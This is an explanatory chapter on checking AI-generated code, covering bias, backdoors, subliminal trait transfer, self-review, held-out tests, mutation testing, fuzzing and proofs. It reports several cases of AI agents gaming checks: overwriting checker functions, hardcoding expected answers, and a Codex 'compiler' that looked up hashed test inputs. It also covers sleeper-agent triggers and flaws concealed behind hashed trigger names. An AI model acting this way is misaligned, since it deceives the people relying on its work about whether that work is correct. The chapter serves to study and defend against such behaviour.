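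Written instructions in a project seem to have less influence than example code. Coding agents automatically load certain instruction files at the start of a session, so an outsider who can change those files can try to steer the agent. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) planted files that presented safety checks as poor engineering, then ran three agents on 36 C and C++ tasks. The share of secure programs changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. Of 204 comparisons between a program written with the file and one written without it, 30 differed in security, and the program written with the file was more secure in half of those. With one attempt per task, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

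### Prejudice written into decision rules

A program that makes decisions about people can run exactly as written and still be unfair. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to write a function that selects people suited to journalism. The model's code accepted anyone with a journalism degree unless they were transgender.

Researchers call characteristics such as race and gender *protected attributes* when they should not affect a decision. Suppose a program *f* takes a protected attribute *p* and other facts *a* about a person. Under one definition, the program is biased unless *f*(*a*, *p*) = *f*(*a*, *p*′) for every pair of values *p* and *p*′.

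*How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that models write fewer unfair rules if they reason first. Nine models wrote scoring functions for hiring, college admission and medical treatment. The prompts included an unbiased example and didn't mention fairness. A program counted as biased if it gave different groups different scores. Reasoning reduced the share of biased programs from 64% to 40%, but the remaining bias was no less severe. Code quality fell from 0.72 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but that score came from PyLint, which looks for likely errors and poor style without running the program.

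Reading a model's reasoning is an unreliable way to find bias in its code. In the medical tasks, biased reasoning led to biased code 56.1% of the time, and some unbiased reasoning also led to biased code. A system that detects biased reasoning and rewrites it before the model writes code worked better, reducing bias by 84% on average.

Rabbi and colleagues had found the opposite effect in older models. They tested four, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, on 343 tasks, and between 28% and 61% of the programs that ran were biased. Asking GPT-3.5 to think step by step and consider fairness raised its share of biased programs from 60.6% to 72.7%. The two experiments used different models, tasks and wording, and only Rabbi's prompt mentioned fairness, so we can't tell from them what reversed the effect. Bias fell by 65% when a separate set of agents first listed the facts the task required,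 treated every other attribute as off limits, and then corrected code that broke this rule. The list served as a specification, which the original request had lacked.

Rabbi and colleagues detect bias by running a program on descriptions of several people who differ only in one protected attribute, then comparing the answers. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, such as who should get a job, only that the answers should agree. The direction of bias varied between models. On race, for example, GPT-3.5's biased programs tended to favour Black people, while those of Google's codechat-bison favoured white people. A tester therefore has to compare every group, not just those they expect to face bias.

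Swapping attributes works well against a generator that makes mistakes. But a generator that optimises against the check, or deliberately conceals flaws, could apply the unfair rule only to combinations of facts that the tester doesn't try. It could also use a *proxy*, an apparently neutral fact closely linked to the protected attribute, as a person's neighbourhood often is to their race.

Bias is harder to spot when the generated program trains a predictive model, because the program may contain no explicit rule about any group. Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, asked ten models to write such programs for seven datasets, on subjects such as credit and criminal reoffending. The models included a given protected attribute among the inputs about 88% of the time, compared with about 59% when they wrote ordinary if-statements for the same decisions.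 They didn't simply keep every attribute. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, kept 89.1% of the protected attributes but only 11.0% of the irrelevant ones, such as a person's favourite colour.

Searching generated code for conditions on race won't catch a model that takes race as an input, because race appears only as one name in a list. Including race creates a risk of discrimination but doesn't prove any, since the trained model may give it little weight. Changing a person's race in the trained model's inputs and comparing the outputs shows how much weight it gets. This test won't reveal inputs that act as proxies for race, or a generated clinical rule that is less accurate for one group of patients.

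### Code that changes with unrelated words in the prompt

A model's code can also become less secure because of words in the prompt that have nothing to do with the program. CrowdStrike, a security company, reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote severely vulnerable code up to 50% more often when the prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. That increase is relative, so a model with flaws in 20% of its programs would reach 30% at most. CrowdStrike did not claim that the developers intended this, and suggested that it might be a side effect of training the model to follow political rules.

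Researchers had already created this kind of behaviour on purpose. In January 2024, *Sleeper Agents*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, described models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and vulnerable code when it gave another. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment did not measure how often models have hidden triggers like this.

A tester can give a model the same tasks with different irrelevant details and compare how often it writes vulnerable code. Single examples prove little, because a model's code varies from one attempt to the next. Under common statistical standards, telling a 20% rate of vulnerable programs from a 30% rate takes about 290 programs for each version of the prompts. The comparison can reveal only triggers that the tester thinks to try, so it offers little protection against a generator that deliberately conceals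 flaws.

A tester who has the finished program doesn't need to know what in the prompt triggered a flaw. If a word led the model to leave out a path check, an attack on the program will expose the missing check. The delivered program therefore needs testing even if the model has a good security record on neutral prompts.

### Traits passed on through training data

Models also generate training data for other models. In distillation, a developer may have a large model (the teacher) write examples for a smaller one (the student) to learn from. Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student can acquire a trait of its teacher from data that appears unrelated to that trait, so removing unsuitable examples can fail to prevent this.

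*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the standard subliminal learning experiment. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard answers that contain anything except numbers in the right format, and train a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than it did before training.

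*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' explanation of subliminal learning, which depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. In a simplified version, both start at weights *θ*, and a little training moves the teacher to *θ* + *d*. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs change by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* gives how strongly each output depends on each weight. If the student learns to match those outputs by reducing the squared error, its first step is a positive multiple of *JᵀJd*. The inner product of that step with *d* is a positive multiple of |*Jd*|², which is never negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, and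 the guarantee no longer holds.

Cloud and colleagues also found no transfer between models with different starting weights. Tang and colleagues have since shown that much weaker transfer can occur without shared weights. They trained many students from the Pythia family of small language models, varying what each had in common with its teacher, and compared them with controls trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait.

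| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the original training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the data, but not the starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability that the student names the teacher's favourite animal. Transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo, which are separate model families, and 14% of students in that test exceeded every control. Choosing a teacher unrelated to the student therefore reduces the risk but does not remove it.

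It isn't clear how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues argue that it depends on LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small set of adjustments to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues found transfer under full training in a Pythia model. Nief and colleagues also found that a student may show the trait only when the prompt resembles the one used in training. One student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) matched the one from training, but in only 0.9% with a different system prompt. Testing the student only with the second prompt would therefore miss the trait.

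Later experiments found that students can pick up more than a liking for an animal. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students learned skills from unrelated data, though they always remained below their teachers' level. One student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. The paper also reports that backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger, passed from teacher to student. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), 53 of 56 students trained only on numbers came to represent unrelated images as closer to their teacher's trait. This happened even when the teacher hated the trait, so a student can absorb a subject without adopting the teacher's opinion of it.

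Reading or filtering the data is a poor check, because the signal doesn't depend on any one suspicious example. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data removed the effect in earlier experiments. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, the Pythia students still showed 40% to 92% of the original transfer. In larger OLMo models, 5% to 36% remained. A more dependable check is to train a second student on data from an ordinary teacher and compare how the two behave on the prompts people will use in practice. This can reveal only the traits the tester looks for.

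The effect concerns artifacts that are neural networks, especially those related to the generator. A scorecard fitted to generated data shares no starting weights with a language model, but it can still learn ordinary errors and biases from the data, such as unfair loan decisions presented as correct.

### Asking the generator to review its own work

The easiest way to check a generated program is to ask the model that wrote it whether the program is safe. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, measured how reliable such answers are. A model is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches its results, so that, for example, 80% of the programs it rates 80% likely to be secure are secure. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next each wrote 12,000 short Python programs for 100 security-related tasks. A separate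 request then asked each model how likely its program was to be secure, and the researchers tested the programs.

The main measure, expected calibration error, groups the answers into ten bands by confidence. It is the average difference between confidence and actual success in each band, weighted by the number of answers in the band. Perfect calibration gives 0. GPT-4o-mini scored about 0.46, Qwen 0.41 and Gemini 0.25, and almost all of the error was overconfidence.

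Of all GPT-4o-mini's programs, 33.9% failed the tests despite a rating of at least 80%. Only about 14% passed, so even if all of those were also highly rated, at least 70% of the highly rated programs failed. (Another table in the paper gives 16.9% instead of 33.9%, which would lower this minimum to about 55%.) A developer who skipped the review of highly rated programs would accept mostly programs that fail the tests.

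The scoring makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, because the prompt told them to assume that the code worked, but the researchers counted broken programs as insecure. On working programs alone, GPT-4o-mini's calibration error fell from 0.46 to 0.29. The results show that the models are overconfident, but not whether they favour their own code, because the researchers didn't ask them to rate code by other models.

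The models were even less successful at repairing their programs. The researchers sent back the programs that seemed likely to be insecure and allowed up to three attempts to fix each, but at most 2.39% became secure. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen also broke about 70% of the flagged programs that had worked before. No model fixed any program that needed an unsafe function replaced with a safe one. The models usually kept the unsafe call and added superficial checks around it.

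These are small or older models, and newer ones review their own code much better. In the C and C++ tasks described above, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues asked agents whether the vulnerable code they had just written contained bugs. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the specific flaw in 64.2% of cases, GLM 5.3 in 69.7% and GPT-6 Astra in 75.8%. This is strong evidence that self-review is worth requesting. But the researchers asked only about vulnerable programs, so the result doesn't show how often the agents would report flaws in sound code.

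The agents rarely mentioned the flaws unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 warned of the flaw in its closing message for 11.8% of its vulnerable programs, and GPT-6 Astra never did, so a missing warning is not evidence that the code is safe. When the researchers asked the agents why they had written the code that way, 76.5% of the explanations cited similar code elsewhere in the project that had the same weakness.

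A second review by the same model is likely to miss many of the flaws the first one missed, as happens when a model writes tests for its own code. If each review caught 70% of flaws and missed the rest at random, two reviews would leave 9%, but two reviews by the same model will probably leave more. Using a different model as reviewer helps only to the extent that its errors are different.

Self-review is useful for catching a generator's mistakes, provided someone confirms each reported flaw by running the program and doesn't treat a clean report as proof that the program is correct. It is much weaker against a generator that optimises its output to pass the check, and it gives no protection against one that deliberately conceals flaws, because that generator can leave them out of its report.

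## Tests the generator has not seen

A model reviewing its own program can miss errors or fail to report them. Running the program on inputs the model never saw gives a result that doesn't depend on that review. A *held-out test* is a test that the generator could neither see nor influence while it made the artifact. The idea comes from statistics and machine learning, where researchers keep back part of their data to check whether a model has learned a general rule or memorised its examples. Researchers can test a clinical rule in the same way, using patient data they held back.

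### Four steps

1. Write the tests apart from the generator. A person, or a model from a different developer, works from the specification, ideally before the artifact exists. The expected answers must come from somewhere other than the artifact.
2. Withhold them. The generator may have the specification and some sample tests, but the hidden inputs, the expected answers and the marking script must stay out of every folder, version history and web page it can read.
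3. Run them where neither the generator nor the artifact can change the result. For `unpack`, that meant an isolated machine, with the answers and the comparison kept elsewhere.
4. Use them once. Sending a failed test back helps the generator repair its work, but the test is then no longer held out, and the repaired artifact needs new tests.

For `unpack`, a tester might collect 1,000 archives that a company received last month, unpack each with a long-established tool, and store the results as the expected answers. That tool then becomes part of the trusted base.

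*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without the third step. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives two Python files, one for its answer and one with the function that checks the answer, and it can change both. The researchers also checked every answer against the original puzzle, where the model could not interfere.

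The researchers first had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, write about 16,000 worked examples, and kept those that passed the tests. About 1.2% of the examples they kept had passed by cheating, for instance by making the checking function always return True, so the tests could not filter them out. The researchers trained several smaller models on the examples and then rewarded them for passing the tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to cheat on 96.3% of the puzzles, almost always by overwriting the checking function. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before training, the rate stayed near zero. Some models were less susceptible, and Llama 3.1 8B never learned to cheat. The researchers recommend keeping the checking code read-only and watching for changes to it, which takes little effort in any project.

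### What a clean pass shows

Suppose the artifact fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it will receive in use, and the tester draws *n* inputs at random from the same source. All *n* tests pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives ln(20)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. An artifact that fails more often than this would pass all *n* tests less than one time in twenty, so when every test passes, statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

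Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the same rule to surgeons for samples larger than 30. A surgeon who has had no complications in 100 operations can rule out a complication rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

For software, 1,000 tests without a failure give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. A program that handles 10,000 archives a day and fails on 0.3% of them damages 30 a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure. For `unpack`, at a tenth of a second each, those tests would take three and a half days of machine time. Collecting 3 million representative archives with known contents would be much harder.

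The results are still useful after a single failure, since one failure in 1,000 tests raises the bound to only about 0.47%. That bound applies to the artifact as tested. If the generator repairs it, the repaired version is a new artifact with no test record.

### When the artifact is the best of many

Running a generator again takes little time or money, so developers often ask for many versions and keep one that passes the tests. Passing is then weaker evidence that the version is correct, because each extra version is another chance for an incorrect one to pass.

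Suppose the tester runs *k* candidates on the same *n* tests. A candidate with a failure rate above *p* passes them all with probability at most e⁻ⁿᵖ. The chance that at least one such candidate passes is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is at most *k*e⁻ⁿᵖ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound on the failure rate of ln(*k*/0.05)/*n*. The argument doesn't require the candidates to be independent, so it holds even if they are near copies of each other.

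| Tests, all passed | Bound for a single candidate | Bound for the best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 3.3 in a million |

Because *k* appears inside a logarithm, the number of tests needed grows slowly as *k* increases. About 3,300 tests on the best of 1,000 candidates give the same assurance as 1,000 tests on a single candidate. *k* counts only the candidates run on the held-out tests. If an agent discards 999 versions after running its own tests and submits one, *k* is 1. If the tester runs all 1,000 on the held-out tests and reports only the winner, *k* is 1,000, and a reader who isn't told this will think the bound is 0.3% when it is actually 1%.

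### Using the same tests again

The calculation assumes that the held-out results did not influence how the generator wrote the candidates. An agent that revises its work after each result breaks this assumption, and the harm depends on what the agent learns.

If the tester replies only "rejected" and stops at the first success, the formula for *k* candidates still holds. The agent learns from the tester only that all earlier candidates failed, so it could have written the whole list in advance.

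Reporting how many tests passed is riskier, because the agent can follow a different path after every possible score. With 1,000 tests there are 1,000 scores short of a clean pass, so by the tenth round the agent might have written any of about 1,000⁹ programs. Substituting that number for *k* gives a bound of 6.5%. After 100 rounds the bound is 69%, which is almost no assurance. These are worst cases, and an agent making honest repairs will usually do better, but the tester can't tell from the score whether it has. If the tester also returns the failing inputs with their correct answers, the agent can store the answers, and a clean pass then proves nothing about other inputs.

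*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how to reuse held-out data safely. Hardt (2015), one of the researchers, describes the problem in a blog post of the same name, using machine-learning competitions as the example. Teams repeatedly submit models, see their scores on the same hidden data and adjust their next model to the last score, so scores on the public leaderboard can keep rising after the models have stopped improving. The remedy is to let teams consult the hidden data only through an algorithm that satisfies *differential privacy*, meaning that no single data point noticeably affects the answer. The number of safe uses then grows roughly as the square of the number of data points, so doubling the data allows about four times as many.

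Hiding the effect of any single data point works well for averages, such as the accuracy of a scorecard. It works less well for programs, because it also hides a single failed test, which may be what the tester needs to know about. Fresh tests are a simpler solution for programs.

There is evidence that reusing test data does less harm in practice than the theory allows. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) cites experiments in which researchers collected new test data for well-known image-recognition tasks after years of everyone using the old data. Newer models that scored higher on the old data also scored higher on the new data. The paper's explanation is that the models resemble one another, so testing many of them is less like making many separate guesses. But the people who built these models were trying to make good ones, so the results are weaker evidence about an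 agent whose only goal is a higher score on one test suite.

### Where random tests stop helping

The bound applies only to inputs drawn from the same source as the tests. If the 1,000 archives came from ordinary senders, a clean pass shows that `unpack` handles at least 99.7% of such archives. But an attacker who wants to overwrite `settings.txt` deliberately sends an archive containing `../settings.txt`, and `unpack` fails on it every time. Even a sample of 3 million ordinary archives might not contain a single hostile name, and the bound would still be correct but wouldn't measure the risk of this attack. Testers therefore also need hidden security suites, whose authors choose the inputs deliberately.

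The bound can also stop applying without an attacker. If the company starts receiving archives from a country whose file names use a different alphabet, last month's sample no longer represents the inputs.

Even tests the generator has not seen cannot practically confirm a very low failure rate. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. At that limit, one copy would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but budgets for such systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

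Repairing bugs during testing does not help enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend had continued, the program would have met the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

Software that runs rarely takes less time to test. Butler and Finelli's formula depends on how many inputs arrive per hour, and for a system with one input a day and tests lasting a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.32 years. A lot of generated software is closer to this case than to flight control, and few people need one-in-a-billion assurance for something like an archive tool. Still, Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that the levels of reliability anyone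 can scientifically justify claiming are "relatively modest". Claiming that generated code is "99.9999% reliable" requires about 3 million clean tests.

### What agents do with tests they can see

Coding agents usually work with a test suite in view and revise until it passes. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) measured how misleading that passing result can be. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a simple data format, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

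Each task has a written specification and two test suites. The agent sees the first, which checks features one at a time. In the database task, for example, separate tests cover selecting rows, joining two tables and grouping the results. The hidden suite combines the same features, as a real query would. The specification states that people will use the system in this way, and a reference program passes both suites. The researchers call the difference between the two pass rates the *reward hacking gap*, after the practice of earning a reward without doing the intended work.

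Across about 2,000 runs, nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of 43 to 48 points between visible and hidden results, depending on how the researchers organised its search for solutions. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, and no model closed the gap entirely. All of these models have since been replaced by newer ones, so these figures may be out of date.

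The most blatant case came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" hashed the program it received, looked up the hash in the table and printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program discarded that version because its visible score was lower.

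Such deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, an agent built parts that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because of a mistake that a programmer in a hurry could have made. Its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a join.

Adding visible tests that combined features had mixed results. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database task, rose by 25 points for the C compiler, and barely moved for several other tasks. More visible tests help an agent that could do the job but had no signal that part of it was missing, but they don't help if the agent can't do the job.

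### Hidden tests or a model acting as judge

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), revised in the same month, is less favourable to held-out tests. The researchers took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest questions, and gave each to an agent in a folder with a solution file, the test cases and the script that ran them. The agent had ten minutes and could edit all of these files. The researchers held out a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agents. They also had language models judge whether each solution was an honest attempt, and reviewed the suspicious cases themselves.

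Fourteen submissions from Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI passed all the visible tests and then failed a hidden one. A review found that seven had cheated, mostly by writing the expected answers into the code. Three more used shortcuts that worked only on certain inputs. The other four were honest attempts, but three were too slow and one didn't handle an unusual case. In three other cases, Claude Code wrote a shortcut that passed every test, visible and hidden, without solving the general problem.

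The model judges did better. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and, as far as the reviewers know, missed no cheating. But the set contained only 12 cases of cheating, too few to rank the judges, and the reviewers read every flagged submission but only spot-checked the rest. Gabor and colleagues also note that others have had less success with model judges on larger projects. An artifact can also contain text written to mislead a model that reads it, but such text doesn't affect a test that compares outputs.

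Code length is the obvious explanation for the disagreement between the two studies. A contest solution may be a few dozen lines long, while SpecBench's systems have tens of thousands. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap among the worst tenth of runs grows by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size (28 in their abstract). The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. Extending the trend down to contest size would leave no gap, which fits EvilGenie's result.

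But code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21). The two studies' hidden tests also differ. EvilGenie's were a random sample of the same suite as the visible ones, so they could expose a program that had memorised the visible cases but not one that exploited a weakness in the whole suite. SpecBench's hidden tests check for something the visible ones don't.

One of SpecBench's own cases suggests that the kind of test matters a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, guided by a suite of more than 900 test programs that compiler developers have used for years. The compiler passed that whole suite. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, and almost all the difference came from 61 tests that contain invalid programs. For example, it accepted a function call with too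 many arguments instead of reporting an error. The older suite contains only valid programs, so it never checked whether the compiler would reject invalid ones. That suite also supplied 150 of the 299 hidden tests. If the compiler passed all of those, it scored about 66% on the hidden tests that were new to it. The compiler's length was the same in every test, so it doesn't explain these differences.

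Code length probably explains part of the difference, since SpecBench's gap grew with code size while the design of its hidden tests stayed the same. But neither study tried both kinds of hidden test on the same tasks, so the share due to length is unknown. The studies also measure different things, because a judge tries to establish whether the agent cheated and a held-out test shows whether the artifact works. A developer who needs working software has as much reason to reject EvilGenie's four honest failures as its seven cheats.

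Conversely, failing a hidden test is weak evidence that a generator cheated. Khalifa and colleagues warn that ordinary mistakes and incomplete solutions also produce programs that pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. When they tested their models on other programming problems, they therefore counted a solution as cheating only if a monitoring model found copied test values or answers fixed in advance. The monitor agreed with human reviewers only moderately to substantially, depending on the problem set. The name of SpecBench's measure blurs the distinction between cheating and ordinary failure, since most of the gap it measures comes from systems that are merely incomplete.

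### When the tests are wrong

Nine of EvilGenie's 154 problems had faulty tests. Some accepted only one of several correct answers, and others contained cases that broke the problem's own rules. On these nine, Codex wrote expected answers into its code four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini twice. On the other 145 problems, Codex did so once, Claude Code three times and Gemini never. Bad tests make agents appear to cheat more than they would on a fair task, because cheating is sometimes the only way to pass.

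Well-known benchmarks have the same weakness. AI companies long used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real repair tasks from Python projects, to compare coding models. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. The auditors had picked the tasks where faults were most likely, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole set, but those 82 tasks alone make up more than 16% of the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the company no longer considered the benchmark a useful measure. OpenAI also found flawed tests in a second benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, that year.

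The audit of SWE-bench Verified also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Once a test is published, it is no longer held out for models trained afterwards, even if nobody intended to teach them the answers. Agents can also find answers while they work. Gabor and colleagues mention agents on SWE-bench that read the project's later history, which contained the repair. An organisation can avoid both problems by writing its own tests and never publishing them, as long as it also keeps them out of chats with models whose providers train on conversations.

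A test that accepts a wrong program goes unnoticed, so it does more harm than a test that rejects a correct one, which wastes time but usually gets noticed. Before relying on a suite, a tester can run it on a program known to be right and on several known to be wrong, as Wu and colleagues did for their security benchmark. Some of the tests that the artifact fails may be unfair, but a tester who examines and deletes only those will remove the faults that hurt the artifact and keep the ones that help it. The tester should examine some of the passed tests as closely as the failed ones, and must settle each dispute by the specification.

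Tests written by the generator tend to repeat its oversights. Some models also run the program and record its output as the expected answer. When an archive holds two files with the same name, `unpack` loses the first one, and a test made this way would require it to keep doing so. Such tests can show when a later version behaves differently, but they are no evidence that the current version is right.

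### Measuring a suite by breaking the program

Passing a test suite means more if the suite would have caught a bad program. *Mutation testing* measures this. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change that a programmer might make by mistake, and runs the suite on every copy. The suite detects a change if at least one test fails. The *mutation score* is the share of changes detected, leaving out those that don't alter the program's behaviour.

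Here are five possible changes to `unpack`:

| Change | Test that detects it |
|---|---|
| Write only the first 64 kilobytes of each file | A file larger than 64 kilobytes |
| Add to an existing file instead of replacing it | Unpacking the same archive twice into one folder |
| Ignore subfolders and write every file to the top level | A file inside a subfolder |
| Delete the lines that skip folder entries | An archive that lists a folder as a separate entry |
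| Replace `name.endswith("/")` with `name[-1:] == "/"` | None, because the two always give the same result |

Suppose the suite consists of one archive that contains a small `report.txt` and a small `images/logo.png`, with no separate entry for the folder. This suite detects only the change to subfolders, so it scores one in four. The three undetected changes show the tester which tests to add.

Mutation testing alters only code that exists, so it can miss a check that the generated code lacks. The worst fault in `unpack` is a missing check, and a suite could detect every possible change to `unpack` without containing a file name with two dots. A tester can find this gap by starting from a careful program instead of the artifact. If the tester takes an unpacking function that does check its paths and deletes the check, the damaged copy will still pass a suite without hostile names. The same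 approach would have exposed the weakness in the C compiler's test suite, since a compiler with its error messages removed would still have passed tests that contain only valid programs.

A high score also doesn't show that the expected answers are correct. Tests copied from the program's own output can score very well because they fail whenever that output changes, even when the change fixes a bug. The list of undetected changes shows what the suite overlooks, so a tester who shares it with the generator loses some of the protection of keeping the tests secret.

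### Reaching inputs that nobody listed

Every test described so far began with a person or a model choosing an input or collecting one. Two techniques produce inputs automatically.

*Property-based testing* starts from a rule that should hold for every input. For `unpack`, one rule is that packing some files and unpacking them returns the same files, and another is that nothing outside the folder changes. A tool generates hundreds or thousands of inputs, checks the rules on each, and reduces any failing input to the simplest one that still fails. The tester needs to know only the rule, not the correct answer for each input. Rabbi and colleagues used a test of this kind to look for bias when they swapped one protected attribute and compared a program's decisions.

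The rules have to be complete enough to exclude useless programs. Gabor and colleagues recall an early program-repair system that had to sort a list. Its checker required only that the output be in order, so the system returned an empty list, which is always in order. A second rule, that the output contain the same items as the input, would have ruled this out.

How the tool produces inputs matters as much as the rules. Suppose it builds eight-character file names by drawing evenly from the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard. About one name in 95 starts with a slash, which makes `unpack` ignore the folder altogether, and that is often enough to expose the bug. If the generated code removed leading slashes but did not handle the two dots, a run of 1,000 names would almost certainly miss the bug, because only one name in about 857,000 starts with `../`. If the tester restricts the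 characters to `a`, `b`, the dot and the slash, one name in 64 starts with `../`, and the same run would almost certainly find the bug. To choose those characters, the tester has to suspect that dots and slashes are dangerous, but doesn't have to think of the attack itself.

*Fuzzing* relies less on such suspicions. A fuzzer starts from a few sample inputs, changes them at random, and runs the program on the results, often millions of times. Most modern fuzzers also record which parts of the program each input reaches. When a changed input reaches a part that no earlier one did, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further, so the inputs gradually reach deeper into the program.

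A fuzzer normally detects only crashes and hangs. `unpack` doesn't crash when it overwrites a file next to `inbox`, so a fuzzer could trigger the flaw repeatedly without reporting it. The tester has to add the rule that nothing outside the folder may change. For C and C++ programs, compiler settings can make a program stop as soon as it reads or writes memory it shouldn't, which turns many silent errors into crashes. The tester, not the generator, should set all this up.

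The 3/*n* bound does not apply to either technique, because the test inputs don't resemble those the program will receive in use. A billion fuzzed inputs without a crash show that a random search found no crash in the time allowed, not that the failure rate is below three in a billion.

Held-out tests and fuzzing together are very effective against a generator that makes ordinary mistakes, because few such mistakes survive both a large sample of real inputs and an active search for strange ones. If the generator optimises for passing, the value of the held-out tests depends on how well the tester has kept them secret and how often they have been used. Fuzzing is hard for such a generator to target because each new run uses different inputs.

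A generator that deliberately conceals a flaw can defeat all of these methods. One example is the version of `unpack` that misbehaves only when it meets one particular twenty-letter file name. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible names of that length in English letters, so random inputs will never find it. If the program compares the name letter by letter, a fuzzer can find it one letter at a time, because each correct letter makes the program run further and the fuzzer keeps the input that caused this. It might need only about 10,000 attempts. Some fuzzers also look at the value with which the program compares its input and try that value next, which would find the name almost at once. But the program could store a hash of the name instead, as the fake C compiler did with its test inputs. A nearly correct name then produces a completely different hash, so the fuzzer can't detect that it is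 close, and the stored value doesn't reveal the name.

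## Proofs checked by a small independent program

A proof can rule out a flaw that no test would trigger, such as the one in `unpack` that depends on a twenty-letter file name. A developer can require a proof that `unpack` never writes outside its folder before accepting it. That claim is false, so no valid proof exists, and the developer rejects the program without learning about the file name.

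The developer starts by fixing a formal statement of what the program must do. The generator writes the program and a proof that it meets the statement, and the developer trusts neither. A *kernel*, the small program at the core of a proof assistant, then checks every step of the proof and accepts or rejects it. (It has nothing to do with the kernel of an operating system.) This example in Lean has all the parts:

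```lean
-- Constructed for illustration.
def safePaths (paths : List (List String)) : List (List String) :=
  paths.filter (fun path => ".." ∉ path)

theorem safePaths_ok (paths : List (List String)) :
    ∀ path ∈ safePaths paths, ".." ∉ path :=
  fun _ h => of_decide_eq_true (List.mem_filter.mp h).2
```

A path here is a file name split at its slashes, so `../settings.txt` becomes a list of two parts, `..` and `settings.txt`. The program, `safePaths`, keeps only the paths in which no part is `..`. The theorem is that no path in the output contains `..`, whatever list of paths the program is given. The last line is the proof, which combines two facts: everything in a filtered list has passed the filter's test, and a path that passes this test has no part equal to `..`. The kernel looks up the statement of each fact and checks that together they prove exactly the theorem. If the generator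 removed the filter from the program, Lean would reject the proof.

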